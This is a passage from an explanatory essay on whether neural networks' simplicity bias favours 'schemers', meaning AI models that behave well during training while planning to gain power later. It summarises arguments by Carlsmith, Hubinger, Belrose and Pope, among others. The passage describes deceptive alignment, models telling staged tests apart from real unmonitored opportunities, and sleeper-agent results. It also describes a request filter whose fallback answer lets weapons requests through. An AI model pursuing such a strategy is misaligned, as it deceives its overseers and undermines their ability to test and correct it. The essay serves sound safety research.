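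The two patterns may apply to different kinds of distance, which would resolve their apparent conflict. The linear result is about moving an input outwards without limit, but pixel values have a maximum. A strange picture may instead contain little that the network's learned features respond to. The network's output would then depend mostly on the constants in the later layers, and could easily be close to the average answer. The claim about constants also describes only a tendency, so a developer can't count on it for a particular input.

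Linear extrapolation is safe if the correct answer changes linearly in that direction and the training data were varied enough to determine the slope. This is plausible for some physical quantities over a limited range, but much less plausible for a decision about whether to help someone.

Whether a constant answer is safe depends on the answer. Suppose 1% of the chatbot filter's training requests ask for help with weapons. The best constant prediction is then a 1% probability that a request should be refused. If the filter refuses only when this probability is above 50%, it will allow every request that gets the constant prediction, including those that ask for help with weapons.

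A different training target could make the constant safer. Suppose the network predicts how good each action would be, where answering a harmless request is worth 1 point, helping with a weapon costs 200 points and passing the request to a person is worth 0. Averaged over the training requests, answering is worth

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 200 = −1.01.

A network that falls back on the average would now pass unfamiliar requests to a person. These numbers are invented, but the calculation shows that developers have some control over what a network does when it falls back on a constant.

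This protection works only if the unfamiliar part of an input affects the output. If a picture has a clear zero in one half and a strange animal in the other, a network that uses only the digit can still answer confidently. The exception filter has a similar problem. Each feature of a request that matches its pattern looks ordinary on its own, and the filter would reverse its answer without falling back on anything.

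## Simplicity arguments about models that behave well only while tested

The failures described so far were accidents of the data or the architecture. A model that can plan could also misbehave on purpose, and only when doing so would serve its goals. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, calls a model a schemer if it performs well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later, for itself or for other AIs. It could then use that power for goals its designers never intended. Other writers call this strategy deceptive alignment.

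For a model that behaves well only while tested, the most important input is a real opportunity to do harm, such as unmonitored access to a company's servers. Developers can't safely train on real opportunities, because a model that took one would already have done the harm. They can only train on imitations, which a capable model may be able to distinguish from real opportunities.

A simplicity bias may not rule out schemers. "Behave well unless you could get away with misbehaving" is a longer rule than "behave well", but a schemer doesn't need that exception. Its whole rule could be "do whatever best serves this goal", from which it could deduce both the good behaviour in training and the later misbehaviour. (The fine-tuned model that turned murderous when told the year was 1984 seems to have followed a similarly short rule.) The number of extra bits, c, in the formula for the posterior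 odds could then be zero or even negative. More training data wouldn't favour a well-meaning model either, because a competent schemer makes no more errors in training.

### The length of the goal

The best-known version of the argument is in a talk by Hubinger (2022), *How likely is deceptive alignment?* It assumes that training has become so demanding that only a model that fully understands what its designers want can do well. Three kinds of model could then get perfect scores:

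- An internally aligned model contains a full description of the designers' goal.
- A corrigibly aligned model contains a pointer to that goal, such as "whatever the designers want", and works out the rest from its knowledge of the world.
- A deceptively aligned model has some other long-term goal and works out that behaving well in training will help it pursue that goal later.

Hubinger treats each model as a combination of a world model, a planning procedure and a goal. All three kinds of model need roughly the same world model and planning procedure, so any difference in description length comes from the goal. An internally aligned model's goal has to specify everything the designers want. A model can instead have a pointer to what they want, which is shorter to describe but has to pick out the right thing. For example, a duckling that follows the first thing it sees has a short pointer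 to its mother, but the pointer fails if a person hatched the egg. Almost any long-term goal can motivate a schemer, so training can select whichever is shortest to describe.

Suppose the full description of the designers' goal takes 500 bits, a reliable pointer to it takes 100, and the shortest long-term goal takes 20. Under the idealized simplicity prior, a schemer with that shortest goal is 2⁸⁰, or about 10²⁴, times as probable as the model with the pointer. Making the designers' goal more complicated would increase the first two numbers and leave the third unchanged. For the same reason, Hubinger is less worried about models trained only to predict text, because prediction is a simple goal.

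### How many bits are at stake

Carlsmith accepts that schemers can probably have simpler goals than aligned models, but thinks the difference may be tiny. A schemer has to understand honesty, helpfulness and the designers' wishes as well as an aligned model does, or it couldn't pretend to be aligned. Since both models already contain these concepts, the relevant difference is how much complexity a model adds by using one of them as a goal.

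Carlsmith makes a rough estimate of how many extra parameters an aligned model would need to represent its goal. If a model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, about 10¹⁵, a 50-bit label is enough to pick out any of them. At one parameter per bit, an aligned model with a goal of average complexity would need at most 50 more parameters than the simplest schemer, which is one twenty-billionth of a model with a trillion parameters.

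Whether 50 bits is a small amount depends on why training favours simplicity. Carlsmith finds one explanation most convincing, that a simpler algorithm improves performance by freeing parameters for other uses. In that case, 50 spare parameters in a trillion would improve performance very little. Under the idealized prior, however, the size of the rest of the model is irrelevant, and being 50 bits simpler makes the schemer about 10¹⁵ times as probable. Carlsmith's reassurance therefore depends on networks not having that prior.

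Carlsmith also asks what "simple" means. Hubinger usually means the length of the code if someone rewrote the network's algorithm in an ordinary programming language, though that length depends on the language. Carlsmith prefers to count the parameters the network uses for the algorithm. Some people call a hypothesis simple because it has a high prior probability, but then "training favours simple models" is true by definition and gives no evidence about schemers.

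To see how much the answer depends on the prior, imagine the model's 2⁵⁰ concepts in a numbered list, with the easiest to use as goals at the top. Carlsmith uses a similar picture, in which the intended goal is number 12,634. Suppose every other concept would produce a schemer (surely too pessimistic). The odds in favour of a schemer are then as follows:

| Weight of the n-th concept | Intended goal is number 12,634 | Intended goal is number 1 |
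|---|---|---|
| Equal for all n | 10¹⁵ to 1 | 10¹⁵ to 1 |
| 1/n | 445,000 to 1 | 34 to 1 |
| 1/n² | 263 million to 1 | 0.6 to 1 |

A weight of 1/n corresponds to a label of about log₂ n bits, and 1/n² to a stronger simplicity bias. The stronger bias helps if the intended goal is the easiest one to use, but makes things much worse if it is far down the list. Under the 1/n weights, the intended goal is less likely than the other goals combined, even when it is at the top of the list.

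Carlsmith suggests that goals that are prominent during training may be easier to use, which would favor the intended goal. It would also favor the goal of getting a high reward, which isn't what the designers wanted, though a model that pursues reward only within the current task is not a schemer.

If training selected very hard for simple goals, it should produce the simplest long-term goal there is, whatever the training task. Carlsmith's example is a model that is trained to collect gold coins but ends up trying to maximize hydrogen. Carlsmith doubts this prediction, and I think most people would. The argument is also in tension with itself, because a schemer behaves well partly to stop training from changing its goal. If training keeps replacing goals with simpler ones anyway, good behaviour doesn't protect the goal, and the model has less reason to scheme.

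Carlsmith also asks why a simplicity bias would apply to goals. If the bias exists because the patterns in real data tend to be simple, that explains why a network would learn simple beliefs about the world, but not obviously why it would learn simple goals, since the data usually contains no true goal to discover.

### The cost of scheming

Unlike an aligned model, a schemer has to work out from its own goal that it should behave well for now, and it has to watch for real opportunities to pursue that goal. Hubinger agrees that this reasoning makes a schemer slower but denies that it makes the model's description longer, because the model can do the reasoning when it runs instead of storing the conclusions in its weights. Carlsmith replies that the reasoning itself could require extra parameters.

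Both could be right, because they measure length differently. A commenter on Hubinger's *Inductive biases stick around* (2019) points out that in a basic feedforward network, each weight acts only once per input. A programmer can repeat a planning step a hundred times with a short loop, but this kind of network needs separate weights for each repetition. Transformers reuse their weights across the tokens of a text, but they still need different layers for steps that depend on one another. A long plan can therefore be simple as code and expensive in parameters. (A model that writes out its reasoning and reads it back can avoid some of this cost.)

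Carlsmith guesses that the disadvantages of the extra reasoning substantially outweigh the benefits of a simpler goal. Developers might also be able to increase those disadvantages, for example by putting models under time pressure or making real opportunities harder to distinguish from traps.

Hubinger is less hopeful, because a preference for fast algorithms seems to make models perform worse. The evidence is double descent, a pattern in which test error falls as networks grow, rises around the size at which they can just fit the training data, and then falls again. In the translation experiment Hubinger cites, the smallest networks that fit the data did worst on new examples. But a network's size is only a rough guide to how much computation its algorithm needs. Another commenter on the 2019 post says double descent disappears if developers stop training once performance on held-out data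 stops improving, as they usually do.

How much scheming adds to a model also depends on what one assumes the model can already do. Steven Byrnes, in a comment on a later essay about scheming, argues that anyone discussing a powerful AI has already assumed that training produced a capable planner, and that scheming then adds only a few steps of reasoning. The model might have to repeat those steps on every task, though, unless it stores the conclusion.

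### Counting possible goals

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) argues that we can't conclude that training will probably produce a schemer just because far more goals lead to scheming than to honest good behaviour.

Belrose and Pope apply the same reasoning to a network that learns to add four-digit numbers. The training set in their example contained 992 of the 100 million possible problems. Almost every function that gets those 992 right is wrong nearly everywhere else, so counting functions would lead us to expect that the network won't learn to add, but in practice it does. Networks can also fit their training data and still fail on new examples. In another experiment they cite, researchers deliberately trained networks to do this, and those networks were right less than 53% of the time on new examples, where guessing would give 50%. Ordinary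 training reached 98.5%.

Belrose and Pope argue that the mistake is relying on the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability when there is no known reason to favour any of them. The result depends on how one divides up the possibilities. For example, one can divide the ways a coin might land into two sides, or into all the angles at which it could come to rest in three dimensions, and those angles are clearly not equally probable.

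Hubinger replied that counting functions is wrong, and that one should count programs or weight settings, since many more of them implement a simple function than a complex one. In the addition example, this count correctly favors always adding. If the 992 training problems were chosen at random, a program that adds correctly on them and outputs 0 elsewhere needs about 18,000 bits to specify which problems they were. Always adding doesn't require those bits, so vastly more programs do it.

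Byrnes makes the connection to scheming explicit. "The goal is" is shorter than "the goal is helpfulness", and whatever happens to fill the unused space becomes the goal. A schemer's short specification and the large number of goals it could have are therefore the same advantage described in two ways. A schemer doesn't need a list of its training examples, unlike the network that outputs 0, because it can work out the desired answer each time.

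This reply preserves the form of the argument but doesn't provide any numbers. Hubinger would be happy to count settings of a real network's weights but thinks nobody understands them well enough to do it. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a post from May 2026, summarizes such arguments as claiming that the more numerous outcome is more likely unless there is a strong reason to expect the other one. In the case of addition, simplicity is such a reason, but the two sides disagree about whether there is one for goals.

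A video-game experiment from 2023 gives some support to Belrose and Pope. Langosco and colleagues trained a model to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand edge of the level, and it learned to go right instead. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels fixed this. The model could have learned some bizarre rule that fitted the new levels too, but it didn't. Byrnes objects that this model was far too limited to scheme. Moving the coin works because the shortcut then fails, whereas a scheming model would notice where the coin was and collect it.

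Belrose and Pope also doubt that a network will have a separate goal that training could swap for another. They expect it to have a collection of habits that different situations activate, and they see a "goal" as just a convenient summary of the resulting behaviour. In one of their examples, a hospital system generates many plans for an operation and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. They expect that, given enough plans, the system would pick something like endlessly cleaning the operating room, which exploits a flaw in the classifier, rather than blackmailing the hospital. It would be useless but not scheming. Belrose later clarified that they hadn't meant to deny that some AIs will be well described as having goals.

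If a model has no separate goal, Hubinger's comparison of goal lengths is much weaker. But messy behaviour can still include long-term planning, as it does in people, so this objection makes the advantage harder to estimate without showing that it is zero.

Finally, Belrose and Pope argue that the biases of real networks count against scheming. Networks tend to learn functions that change slowly with the input, and a schemer has to change its behaviour abruptly in response to a subtle sign that nobody is watching. This seems right if that change would often occur during training, but the argument is weaker for a real opportunity to misbehave unobserved, which may never appear in training.

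### Why Hubinger hopes networks lack a true simplicity prior

In a forum discussion, Belrose suggested that the simplicity prior was, if anything, good news for alignment. Hubinger disagreed, saying that essentially all of the hope in networks' inductive biases came from their being unlike an actual simplicity prior. Hubinger's view is nearly the reverse of the argument that networks can be trusted because they are biased toward simplicity.

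A pure simplicity prior ignores running time. It therefore favors a schemer with a simple goal without penalizing the extra reasoning that scheming requires. In a real network, computation is limited, so that extra reasoning may count against the schemer.

Another, more speculative reason concerns Solomonoff prediction. With unlimited computing time, the shortest program that fits the data might simulate a simple universe in which intelligent beings evolve. Those beings could work out that somebody is using their universe to make predictions, and give correct answers until a wrong one would benefit them. Some people reply that Solomonoff's bound limits the damage, but one wrong answer on an important input would account for very little of the loss the bound allows. Carlsmith doubts that arguments assuming unlimited computing time deserve much weight, if any. Belrose and Pope point out that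 nobody could actually run Solomonoff prediction.

Belrose replied to Hubinger that the simplicity in question wasn't simplicity in Solomonoff's sense, and that it would be a shock if networks' bias had anything to do with Kolmogorov complexity. So they agree that real networks don't have the idealized prior, but disagree about what the actual bias favours.

There may also be less reason for Hubinger's hope as models improve. The 2022 talk predicts that developers will move towards stronger simplicity biases, because simple algorithms generalize better. *Inductive biases stick around* adds that larger models can be simpler than smaller ones in the relevant sense, and that the bias still matters even with a lot of data. If Hubinger is right, changes that make a model more accurate on ordinary inputs could also make it more likely to scheme.

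### The probabilities people give

Carlsmith puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for models that pursue goals coherently, understand their own situation, are somewhat better than humans, and have gone through standard training on varied, long real-world tasks. Simplicity arguments contribute little to this estimate. Carlsmith is more concerned that many different goals would motivate scheming if scheming is a good way to gain power.

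Belrose and Pope suggest a probability of 0.1% or less that scheming will arise spontaneously in future AI systems. In *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, Wheaton argues that scheming depends on four properties, one of which is goal-directed behaviour. The estimates aren't directly comparable, because Carlsmith assumes some of what the others think is unlikely. In his talk, Hubinger calls deceptive alignment the default outcome but gives no percentage. He says the disadvantage of a well-meaning model could be 10 bits, which might be fairly easy to overcome, or 10,000 bits, which might require a very different way of training.

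### What experiments have measured

Several premises of the simplicity argument are empirical, and the best tested is that training favours simple functions. The argument also needs training to reach much the same solution whatever path it takes, and Hubinger cites evidence on both sides. Some networks that learn arithmetic give poor answers for a long time and then settle on an exact algorithm. But copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned on the same data, sometimes behaved very differently on new kinds of examples. If the path matters, comparing the lengths of finished models isn't enough to predict which one training will produce. For that case, Hubinger separately argues that gradient descent would turn a model's rough early goals into long-term ones because this immediately improves its performance.

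Emergent misalignment takes only small weight changes, which fits Carlsmith's view that using an existing concept in a new way adds little complexity. Narrow misbehaviour takes a larger change, which is evidence against the general claim that exceptions add little complexity. But that result may not apply to a schemer, which would work out from its goal when to misbehave. The sleeper agents still misbehaved when triggered after safety training, but researchers had trained them to do so.

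None of these experiments measured how many bits separate a schemer from an equally capable model that has good goals. Staged opportunities to misbehave could at least reveal whether some models scheme. Hubinger expects these tests to catch early schemers but warns against simply training the caught models to stop, because becoming more cautious about when to act may be a smaller change for a model than giving up its goal.
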